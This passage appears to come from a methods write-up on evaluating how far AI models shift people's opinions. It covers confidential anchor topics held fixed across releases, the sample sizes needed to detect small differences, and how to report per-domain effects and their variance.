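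A newer model might score higher than an older one only because its topics were easier. To prevent this, two topics per domain should stay the same from one release to the next. Researchers would test the new model and an old one on these ten anchor topics at the same time, since public opinion may also have shifted. They would need about 70 conversations per model on each anchor topic, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The old model has to remain available, which isn't guaranteed. Kowal and colleagues found that Google had already withdrawn some versions of Gemini 2.5. The anchor topics should also stay confidential, or developers could train their models on them.

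An evaluation should report the effect in each domain, the attempt rate, the highest plausible effect on each dangerous subject, and the variances with their margins of error. Readers need the variances to predict the effect on a new topic. Suppose a model averages 12 points over the 50 topics, and its true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points from topic to topic. Its developer could say that the model moves people by about 12 points on average on topics from the five lists, and by anywhere from 2 to 22 points on the next topic drawn from them.
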